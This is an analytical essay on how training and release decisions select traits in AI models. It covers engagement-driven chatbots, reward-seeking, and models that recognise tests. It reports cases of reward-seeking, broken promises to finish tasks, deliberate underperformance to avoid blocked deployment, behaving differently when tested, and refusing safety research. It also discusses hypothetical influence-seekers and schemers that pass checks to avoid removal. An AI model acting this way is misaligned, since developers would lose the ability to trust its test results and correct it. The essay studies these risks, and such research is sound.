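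They also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But the longer training was unstable, so a better method might give a different result, and all of the ratings came from simulated users. Still, the experiments reproduce the flattery without any selection between models, which makes direct training the better explanation for why GPT-4o learned it. Selection does more to explain why OpenAI released HH over its staff's objections.

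### Replies that please and replies that bring people back

A company that selects for immediate approval may end up with a different chatbot from one that selects for return visits. An early example comes from Chai, an app for talking to invented characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) kept the chatbot's weights fixed and added a second model, which chose one of the chatbot's four draft replies to each message. They trained three versions of this second model and compared each with a chatbot that had none, using separate groups of new users.

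| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A team judging by conversation length would have picked the version that predicts whether people keep talking, which had the smallest gain in retention. The version that also predicts whether people ask for a different reply had the largest gain, although its lead over the version that predicts only those requests is within the margin of error.

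The retention gains grew over the 30 days, but they would have grown in the same way if users were just slightly less likely to leave on any given day, so the growth doesn't show that the chatbot gained more and more influence over them. The experiment also doesn't show whether people returned because the replies were better or because they had formed a habit. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot and the second model in turn on the latest conversations, which would have let users' changed behavior shape the next chatbot.

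Meta later brought retention into training less directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal from real users to train on. They compared thumbs ratings with the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply in the Meta AI chatbot. Hearts had the strongest link with retention. New users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The researchers then trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

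The new reward was myopic, since it scored one reply by its chance of getting a heart. Yet the researchers had chosen hearts partly because they predicted return visits. Retention thus influenced what the chatbot learned even though no reply got credit for bringing anyone back. (The link was only a correlation, so training a chatbot to collect more hearts might not bring more people back.)

They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

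| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model also learned to end conversations, because people often leave a heart at the end of one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user whose messages made no sense, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. Training a chatbot on a reward for single replies can make it end conversations, while a later comparison based on return visits would probably favor a version that kept users talking.

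The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. If people who use the chatbot for these purposes also became more likely to return, a release would shift the audience toward them, as in the example of the warm chatbot. Han and colleagues didn't report retention for the three versions, so this is a guess.

Han and colleagues do propose an outer loop of their own. Across ten earlier models, the average predicted heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rate in live tests, so a company could use the predictor to block a release that would please users less. They recommend doing this only together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the predictor mainly rewards a positive tone and tends to penalize justified refusals.

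### Six more months of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Altman announced that subscribers could have it back, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). By August 12, it was a standard option for all paying users, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI removed it again on February 13, 2026, but business customers could use it in custom chatbots until April 3 and developers kept access through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

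The protest prolonged the model's use in ChatGPT by about six months. OpenAI (2026) explained in its retirement notice that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

Emotional attachment was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 social media posts about it. About 27% expressed attachment, for example by describing GPT-4o as a companion. Other users complained that work they had carefully tuned had stopped functioning, or that they had paid for a choice of models and lost it. Posts are a poor guide to how most users felt, but they were the part of the reaction OpenAI could easily see.

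After the first protest, Altman made GPT-4o's future depend on how much people used it. "We will watch usage," he wrote in a post quoted in Roth's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*. By January, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Free users couldn't select the model, so the share must have been higher among those who could.

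Low use may not have been the only reason for the retirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. Users protested again, this time without success.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, mentions one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead people to oppose its removal. GPT-4o seems to be an example. Its warmth helped keep it available, which didn't require the model to aim to stay in use. But this only gave the same model six more months of service. For the warmth to be inherited, it would also have to reach later models.

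### What later models inherited

GPT-5 was initially an exception to this pattern. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to push back against delusions, and some users found it cold. OpenAI then changed course, and says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new settings for warmth.

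So a trait of GPT-4o influenced its successors because developers heard what people missed and tried to recreate it, whereas population-based training copies weights. Recreating a trait from user feedback can pass on warmth, which users can describe and request, but not a hidden quirk. The copy also wasn't very close. Fortune reported that GPT-4o's remaining fans still found GPT-5.2 comparatively cold.

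Habits could also have been passed on through training data, as the goblins may have been, because OpenAI's post-training uses example responses written by people or by existing models. Users' ratings are another possible route. Someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot for a year may come to expect flattery and give a less flattering successor lower ratings. Training on those ratings would then make the successor more flattering. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much either route contributed, and people who already liked flattery may simply have been more likely to stay.

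Because the new settings let users select a tone for themselves, a warm style needs only enough loyal users for the company to keep offering it, whereas HH had to do well on average across everyone in the test.

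## Developers who retrain until the checks pass

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it in situations they kept out of its training, such as a chance to lie about unfinished work. If it behaves badly, they change the training data or the reward and test again until a version passes. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy.

Developers who retrain a model until it passes their checks are running an outer loop, in which each iteration is a whole training run or a late stage of one. Gradient descent doesn't use the check results, but they help determine which behavior survives. Developers run the loop to get rid of bad behavior, and it often works. But a check removes only the models that fail it, and models can pass for different reasons.

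### How a pattern of computation gains influence

In December 2025, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the behavioral selection model as a general way to think about this. It treats a trained network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect what the network does. The more the network's actions would change without a pattern, the more influence that pattern has. Patterns gain influence when the behavior they cause gets them selected.

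Reinforcement learning selects patterns through reward. Suppose one pattern makes a coding agent look for unclosed brackets before it submits a program. If those programs receive more reward, training strengthens the computations that led to the search, including this pattern.

Mallen calls a pattern a motivation, or an X-seeker, if it favors actions that it expects to lead to X. This doesn't imply a long-term plan, and X can be as small as a closing bracket.

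Mallen's main example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing test cases and for a good score from a second model. The causal graph is then roughly a chain:

action → passed test cases and a good score → reward → influence in deployment → whatever that influence brings about

Deployment here means any time when the model does useful work, inside the company or outside it. Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible on this chain:

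- Fitness-seekers aim at influence itself or at a close cause of it. A reward-seeker is the standard example.
- Schemers aim at something further along the chain, such as long-term power, and want influence as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, each suited to some of the tasks, that together earn full reward.

All three can behave identically throughout training, so reward can't favor one over the others. Which one develops depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, meaning everything besides reward that makes a motivation likely, such as habits from pretraining or an advantage for simple motivations that apply everywhere.

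An agent with the motivation developers want is often slightly worse at earning reward. If one of ten test cases contains a mistake, an agent that writes the program its user asked for passes nine, while an agent that wants reward can pass all ten by matching the mistake.

### Adding the release decision

On this chain, a pattern can gain influence only through reward. Developer iteration adds a second route:

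action → what developers see in their checks → decision to release or retrain → influence in deployment

An action can now earn reward and still make the pattern behind it lose influence. Mallen's clearest case is an "honest test", in which developers openly and credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency. An influence-seeker wants to keep its influence on the model's behavior, so it gives up the reward to avoid being removed. No motivation was fitter than reward-seeking without the checks, but influence-seeking does better once they are added.

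The influence-seeker accepts a loss now for a later benefit, as the steering learners did in the two-number test. Unlike them, it must have learned what it could gain, which requires having learned that developers act on what they see.

A model that works as its developers intend also declines the offer, so the test doesn't distinguish it from an influence-seeker. Suppose each training run produces a model with a single kind of motivation, and developers retrain from scratch until a model passes. Suppose also that intended models and influence-seekers each pass 90% of the time, and reward-seekers 10%.

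| | Works as intended | Reward-seeker | Influence-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good training, before the check | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Good training, after the check | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| Bad training, before the check | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Bad training, after the check | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The check helps in both cases, and with bad training it makes an intended model five times as likely. But it makes an influence-seeker more likely by the same factor. The check therefore doesn't change the odds between those two, which after training were ten to one in the first case and even in the second.

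Developers rarely start from scratch, though. If a reward-seeker fails and they train it further on cases like those in the check, it may learn to pass while still seeking reward. Once reward-seekers also pass 90% of the time, the check no longer distinguishes them from other models, so bad training again leads to a reward-seeker in 90% of releases.

### What remains after the obvious cases are gone

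Mallen developed this concern in *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026), which argues that developers would probably notice reward-seekers at first. Besides using honest tests, they could check a model's work with careful grading that they had kept out of training, or catch the model trying to take control of its own reward. This evidence would show that something was wrong, though it might not identify reward-seeking in particular.

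If developers' training keeps producing misaligned models, careful testing can reveal the problem but not fix it. They can then deploy a model they know is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Mallen expects competition to push some of them to train against the warning signs, which favors models whose misalignment is hardest to notice. Such a model could be an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust honest tests.

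Influence-seeking could also come directly from reinforcement learning. Many training methods limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Once an update reaches that limit, more reward doesn't give a pattern of behavior more influence, so training may favor patterns that do what strengthens them over patterns that take risks for very large rewards.

Mallen qualifies the argument in several ways. The types are idealized, and real models will probably have mixed motivations with blurred boundaries. Fitness-seekers are also far from certain to arise at all. Pretraining still strongly affects current models, and many of them probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward. Developer iteration may also select for the motivations that developers intend. Mallen later added that the argument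 leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them, which could matter most.

The argument therefore gives the direction of selection but doesn't estimate its strength. It also depends on the checks. An honest test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model has reason to doubt that developers will let it keep the reward. If it declines, developers can't tell whether it suspected a trick or had good reasons.

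### Reinforcement learning and siding with the grader

The first step in this argument is that reinforcement learning makes models care about what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

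They changed those beliefs by training copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader favored double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders favored single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

R(grader wants double, leaders want single) − R(grader wants single, leaders want double)

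A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the opposing one. The opposing preference is essential because, in earlier trials with only one preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style in those trials might just have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues measured this gap at four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users, leaders and EU law against one another. If the model had become better at absorbing documents in general, those gaps should have widened too.

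The same method also worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Promises broken | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the job finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in the run and about 68 late in it. The late model's 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the model may already have been acting as if the grader wanted the job finished.

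Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provided a separate check on the method. In one, the average gap in the grader's favor on a question of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

The results from Højmark and colleagues are good evidence for the route through reward, although they come from one training run and mostly short tasks. They provide little evidence about the route through release decisions, because the models compared were stages of that run and no developer had chosen between them. Their definition also covers a model that pleases the grader in order to protect its influence. But the late model sided with the grader against the company's leaders, who presumably have a say in what gets released, which fits reward-seeking somewhat better than influence-seeking. A sharper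 test would use documents in which the grader rewards a behavior and the release team rejects models that show it. Researchers could then see whether models shift toward the release team after several rounds of developer iteration.

If developers began to train against this measurement, it could fail like any other check. A commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether it works partly because nobody trains against it yet. Højmark and colleagues are themselves unsure that it will work on future models, which might detect that someone has altered their beliefs.

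### Models that recognize a test

Developers could create evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by repeatedly adjusting the training until a model passes. They may end up with a model that behaves well when a situation looks like a test. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Recognizing tests therefore explains part of the model's good results, but the experiment doesn't show why the model came to recognize them more during training.

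Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more aware of being tested, even if developers never iterate on alignment tests. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same o3 run and read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment tasks. Working out what a task rewards seems to help with many kinds of problems.

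This growing awareness didn't always improve the model's behavior. In one task, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started. A competent influence-seeker that recognized the test would have behaved better, so this is mild evidence against influence-seeking at that stage.

In another test, which is closer to what Mallen describes, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. The released version deliberately scored low in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% before alignment training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment were at least part of the reason. Experiments with reworded prompts suggest a simpler explanation, that o3 misunderstood what its users wanted.

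Alignment training had uneven effects on the model's reasoning about grading or oversight. On an impossible coding task, the share of cases with such reasoning barely fell between the end of the run and release, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight, and OpenAI couldn't yet tell which. OpenAI also describes how iteration could add to the problem, because developers turn the misbehavior they catch in deployment into new tests and then work to improve the scores.

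Newer models have done better on alignment tests while showing more awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment and mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar pattern. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior by Astra, compared with 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior, so awareness that the models put into words can't explain the improvement.

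OpenAI also built some of its tests after Astra had finished training, so they can't have influenced that training. In one of them, Sol tried to get around a warning in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. If developers retrain because of a bad result, the test loses this advantage, because the next model has been selected partly by that test. A new test can also still be recognizable as a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

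A model could preserve its traits more directly by interfering with research on its successors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for such sabotage in three Claude models and found none, though two of them often refused openly to help with certain safety research, such as work that would reduce a model's autonomy. The institute also found no sabotage by Astra, and very few refusals. These results are reassuring about models that act carelessly, but an influence-seeking model that suspected a test would also have done the work without sabotaging it.

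None of these results isolates the effect of developer iteration. A company could test for it by running two series of ten revisions to later training, both starting from the same trained model. Developers would base the revisions in the first series on alignment test results, and in the second they would make changes of similar size without looking at the results. If only the models in the first series became better at recognizing new tests, selection by the developers would be the likely cause.

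### A predictor that faces the same checks

Most of this applies to models that developers train by reinforcement learning. A pure predictor that learns from a fixed archive gets no reward for its actions, so it lacks the first route to influence. Its training doesn't teach it to work out what a grader will reward, except as a fact about the people and systems in its data.

The second route remains because developers still decide which predictor to release. If they compare predictors on recorded questions with known answers, this check selects for accuracy, as the loss does.

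A predictor can pass the checks without being accurate when developers judge whether its answers look right, for example by asking staff which predictor seems more sensible about questions that nobody can settle yet. Developers would then tend to keep a predictor that shares their opinions. Over several generations, this could make agreement with the developers self-perpetuating, even though no predictor tried to stay in use.

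## How strongly real outer loops select

Staff who pick the predictor they find most sensible may choose between only a handful of candidates a year, while gradient descent has adjusted each candidate's weights many thousands of times. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an outer loop can reward a model for effects that its loss ignores. But he expects two kinds of outer loop to be much weaker than gradient descent: researchers trying out learning algorithms and keeping the best, and the general tendency of traits that propagate themselves to become more common. He thinks both are weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely a model is to scheme.

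He makes this last claim in a footnote, without measurements. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues can't settle it, because they used up to 1,000 learners and sometimes compared them after every step, which no company does with a large model.

### Where an episode ends

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actually penalizes a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this episode can't be longer than six months, because no update responded to anything later, and it may be much shorter. The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural to the developers, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, with a reward at the end. Developers can easily assume that the two are the same, and Carlsmith worries that his terminology will encourage this.

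In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Calling a day an episode doesn't determine what training will teach. Carlsmith understood from researchers that plain policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, teach the agent to take the point. But he wondered whether training would reinforce whatever policy had led to a good day, such as one worth 10 or 11 points when the agent expected 5 or 6.

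On average it wouldn't, for the same reason that REINFORCE led to defection in the repeated game. Taking earns one point more than giving on both good and bad days, so the agent learns to take.

Outer loops can make the incentivized episode longer than the intuitive one. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, with ordinary updates during play. A developer then keeps the agent that did best in the last game. This selection would favor an agent that could sacrifice early games to play the last one better.

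Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode is hard to apply here because he explains it in terms of what the gradients respond to, and the StarCraft developer's choice involves no gradient. If only gradients count, the choice doesn't lengthen the episode, but if every kind of selection counts, a chatbot's episode includes all the months in which its users' reactions affected decisions about its successor.

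A commenter on Carlsmith's text objects that the concept is confused, so some of his conclusions about goals beyond the episode don't follow. The commenter allows that this may make little difference in practice, if it only means that something Carlsmith treats as impossible by definition is rare instead. Carlsmith acknowledges part of the problem. A supervisor might predict how many gold coins an action will eventually bring and reward the action immediately, so that the gradients reflect consequences that haven't happened yet. Carlsmith chooses not to count such predictions.

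It seems better to ask how strongly training rewards effects at each delay than to look for the point where the episode ends. The pressure might be strong within a conversation and very weak for effects that appear only in a release decision. Carlsmith's claim is then about how strong the pressure is, which simple calculations can test.

### What one choice can do

A choice among n candidates has n possible results, so it supplies at most log₂ n bits of information, which is about 3.3 bits for ten candidates and 10 for a thousand. So if each candidate has a small probability p of having some trait, the winner has it with probability at most n · p, however strongly the choice favors it. For example, if a trait appears in one training run out of a million, the best of 1,000 runs has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of having it.

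Real choices achieve much less, because a candidate's score depends mostly on other things. Suppose that the trait and the score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.1:

| Candidates | Most bits the choice can supply | Winner's expected lead in score (standard deviations) | Expected shift in the trait (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
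| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 0.32 |

Training 1,000 candidates instead of ten costs a hundred times as much and roughly doubles the shift.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a model passes or fails supplies up to one bit per attempt, so a run with a million attempts can supply up to a million bits. Carlsmith is right by a wide margin about total volume. But under a myopic loss, none of those bits credit an output for its later effects. If a trait brings a delayed benefit without raising the current loss, such as a preference for one of two equally accurate phrasings, gradient descent doesn't oppose it on average, and even a weak outer loop could determine whether the model acquires it. If the trait reduces accuracy, the outer loop has to overcome gradient descent, which is much stronger.

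Selection can accumulate over rounds if the winners become the parents of the next round and new variation keeps appearing. In population-based training (PBT), the top fifth of learners leave two copies each and the bottom fifth leave none, which amounts to 0.4 bits of selection per round. Over the 1,000 steps of the two-number test, copying every 100 steps gives at most 4 bits, while copying after every step gives up to 400. Changing the copying interval can therefore change the strength of an outer loop a hundredfold, even if the score stays the same.

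### What happens between the rounds

Selection on a trait has little lasting effect if training undoes it before the next round. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two processes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z measures how much of the trait a model has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and z̄ and w̄ are the population averages of each. The change Δz is a copy's trait at the next round minus its parent's trait now. The first term is selection, which is positive when models with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is transmission, which covers any change to the trait after copying.

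In the two-number test, let z be the second guess. Learners with z above 0.5 have easier data, so they tend to leave more copies, and the selection term is positive. Gradient descent then pulls large values of z back toward 0, which makes the transmission term negative. Steering spreads only if the selection term is larger in magnitude than the transmission term.

While steering is rare, a steering learner leaves about 1.34 copies per round. Selection then wins if gradient descent removes less than about a quarter of the guess between rounds. With a learning rate of 0.01 this allows an interval of about 14 steps, and with a rate of 0.1 it allows only one. (This holds only while the guess stays above 0.5.)

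The equation also shows why it matters whether models inherit weights. Suppose a company trains ten models from scratch, releases the best, and then trains ten more from scratch with the same recipe. The winner may happen to have an unusual habit, but the new models will have it only as often as the first ten did, so the transmission term cancels the gain from the selection term.

A company that changes its recipe to match the winner's can keep part of the gain. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice among training recipes as selection in a Wright-Fisher population, a standard genetics model in which each generation's parents are drawn at random, with fitter ones more likely to be chosen. Each recipe has one heritable trait, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly later training imposes the demands of a new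 set of tasks. One of the paper's results assumes that the recipe affects the outcome only through this number. Real recipes differ in many ways, so a developer who picks one for its test scores also gets its other effects.

### The same equation inside reinforcement learning

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for a single model during reinforcement learning. Their population consists of pairs of a prompt and an answer. The weight ω of a pair is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. These ratios always average 1, so w̄ disappears from the equation:

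ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω · Δs)

Here s is the pair's score for some trait, such as sycophancy, and T is the average score across the model's answers. The second term is zero for any trait of the text itself, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model writes it. The term can be nonzero for a trait that researchers measure from the model's internal activity, because an update can change how the model represents the trait.

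Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it becomes more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. They first trained a tiny model on 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, which let them calculate every term exactly. Under the same reward, the trait became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model 512 other questions with two different wrong hints each and checked whether its answer changed with the hint. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time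 ended up following almost every wrong hint. The covariances they estimated during training added up to nearly the change they measured directly.

Each run took 100 updates, with 1,600 questions and eight answers to each. An inner loop can therefore spread a habit through nearly all of a model's relevant answers with far less training than a serious run. This supports Carlsmith on the relative strength of the two loops. The habit was rewarded immediately, though, since a hint that is right half the time beats a guess among four options. Reinforcement learning with a myopic reward does not similarly favor answers that make later questions easier, but an outer loop can if its w depends on performance after the questions have changed.

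### Outer loops in use today

Outer loops can lead to steering if candidates are able to affect the data on which the loop later compares them. Several kinds of loop that developers now use differ on this, and on what one round passes to the next:

| Outer loop | What the next round inherits | Rounds | Can candidates affect their later data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Weights and settings | Dozens to thousands per run | Yes, if they learn from live data |
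| Evolution strategies | Weights, blended from many copies | Often hundreds | Usually not, because the tasks are fixed |
| Random guesses near pretrained weights | Nothing, because selection happens once | One | Not on fixed tests |
| Evolved prompts and programs | Text or code | Dozens to thousands | Only if scored in live use |
| AI systems that run training experiments | Usually recipes, sometimes weights | Varies widely | Yes, in live tests |
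| Learned training rules | The rule | Thousands or more | Yes, by design |
| Release decisions | Recipes, data and sometimes weights | A few a year | Yes |

Evolution strategies come closest to making selection the whole of training. The method makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, scores them, and moves the original toward the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models with billions of weights. There is no gradient descent between rounds to work against selection. If developers scored each copy over a period long enough for its answers to affect its users, the method would reward that influence as readily as accuracy. In practice they mostly score copies on fixed problems with known answers, so influence on users can't affect the score.

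A simpler method makes random changes to pretrained weights, tests each result on a task, and combines the predictions of the best ones. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that versions of a pretrained model that are good at particular tasks lie densely around its original weights. If that is right, a modest number of random changes can find useful specialists. Keeping the best 1% supplies only about 6.6 bits of selection, but finding something common takes few bits. Few bits would also be enough to find an unwanted trait that many nearby versions share.

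Developers also evolve text. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose edits to programs, scores the results automatically, and starts later edits from the best programs so far. It found a faster way to do part of the training for Gemini, the model family that proposes the edits. Here a model's output affected its successors, but faster code doesn't give them the model's habits. An evolved prompt could pass on a habit more easily, because an instruction to flatter that wins one live test with users may be the starting point for the next.

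AI systems that run training experiments, such as YouTube's, can considerably increase the number of selection rounds, though some of these loops, like the one in *A-Evolve-Training*, don't pass weights from one round to the next. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that such systems don't yet replace human researchers, based on early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval. People still make many of the choices in these loops, and they can notice a strange winning model before they train new models from it.

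### Outer loops that set the horizon

Some outer loops adjust the learning process itself, including the discount factor γ. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as one now. Researchers normally choose γ by hand, as Krueger and colleagues did when they set it to 0 in the repeated game. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Xu, van Hasselt and Silver used an algorithm to adjust it during training.

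Their agent first makes an ordinary update with the current γ, which turns its weights θ into θ′. It then collects new experience, and an outer objective scores the updated agent using a second discount, γ′, which the researchers fix in advance. The outer loop calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed θ′, and how that would have changed the outer score:

change in γ ∝ (slope of the outer score with respect to θ′) × (slope of θ′ with respect to γ)

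The one-player dilemma from the unit tests shows what this does to a myopic learner. Cooperating there costs 1/2 now and brings 1 on the next step, so an inner loop favors it if γ is above 1/2. If both loops use REINFORCE, q is the probability of defecting and η is the inner learning rate, multiplying the two slopes gives an average change in γ proportional to

η · [q(1 − q)]² · (γ′ − 1/2)

The outer loop raises γ when γ′ = 0.99, and once γ passes 1/2, the inner loop also starts to teach cooperation. When γ′ = 0, the outer loop lowers γ, so a learner that starts at γ = 0 stays myopic. The longer horizon comes entirely from the researchers' choice of γ′. PBT, by contrast, produced cooperation in the same game while ranking players on a single immediate reward.

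The example also shows a weakness in measuring selection by counting bits. Choosing between γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 takes one bit, yet it reverses the direction of every later update. In the Price equation, the outer loop has changed the transmission term, so it doesn't need to select strongly if it can redirect gradient descent.

Later work gives the outer loop control of the whole update rule. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues have each agent output a choice of action and a list of numbers with no preset meaning. A second network takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and computes how both outputs should change. The outer loop trains this second network so that agents that learn from it collect more reward over their lifetimes. Rules learned in small, artificial environments also worked on Atari games, and the list of numbers came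 to work much like estimates of future reward.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) does this at a much larger scale, with a population of agents in many complex environments. The resulting rule outperformed every human-designed rule on the Atari benchmark and also performed well on difficult benchmarks not used in its discovery.

A new agent inherits the update rule but not an earlier agent's weights, so accidental habits disappear while habits the rule tends to produce persist. The outer loop keeps a method of making predictions because it helps agents earn reward, and doesn't separately require the predictions to be accurate. This is fine for playing Atari. But if someone used such a loop to train a public forecaster and measured lifetime performance on live events, the rule could come to produce forecasters that influence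 those events, even if each update looked like an ordinary correction of a forecast.

### When the outer loop is the short-sighted one

Outer loops can also shorten the horizon. When Wu and colleagues tuned learning rates over 100 steps, they got rates that were far too low. This problem arises when the loss is much steeper in some weights than in others.

In a simple example, one weight has a curvature of 1 and another has a curvature of 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.5, the steep weight gets near its best value within a few steps, but noise keeps it jumping around. The shallow weight covers only 5% of the distance to its best value in 100 steps, though it would cover 99% in 10,000. Lowering the rate to 0.005 soon removes almost all of the jumping, but the shallow weight then covers only about 5% of the distance in 10,000 steps. A tuner that compares learning rates over only 100 steps therefore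 measures most of the benefit of the lower rate and almost none of the lost progress on the shallow weight.

Discovered training rules have a similar limit. Their outer objective covers an agent's whole lifetime, but tracing a rule's effect through thousands of updates takes too much memory, so researchers trace it through a short run of updates at a time.

An outer loop thus has its own horizon, which may be longer than the inner loop's but still too short for the developers' purposes. A loop that evaluates models over 100 steps could reward a model for making its data easier within those steps, even if this ruined the data afterwards. Lengthening the horizon would discourage that kind of steering but could reward slower kinds.

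### Why some traits spread during reinforcement learning

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues study the inner loop, asking which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies these pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. They checked it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

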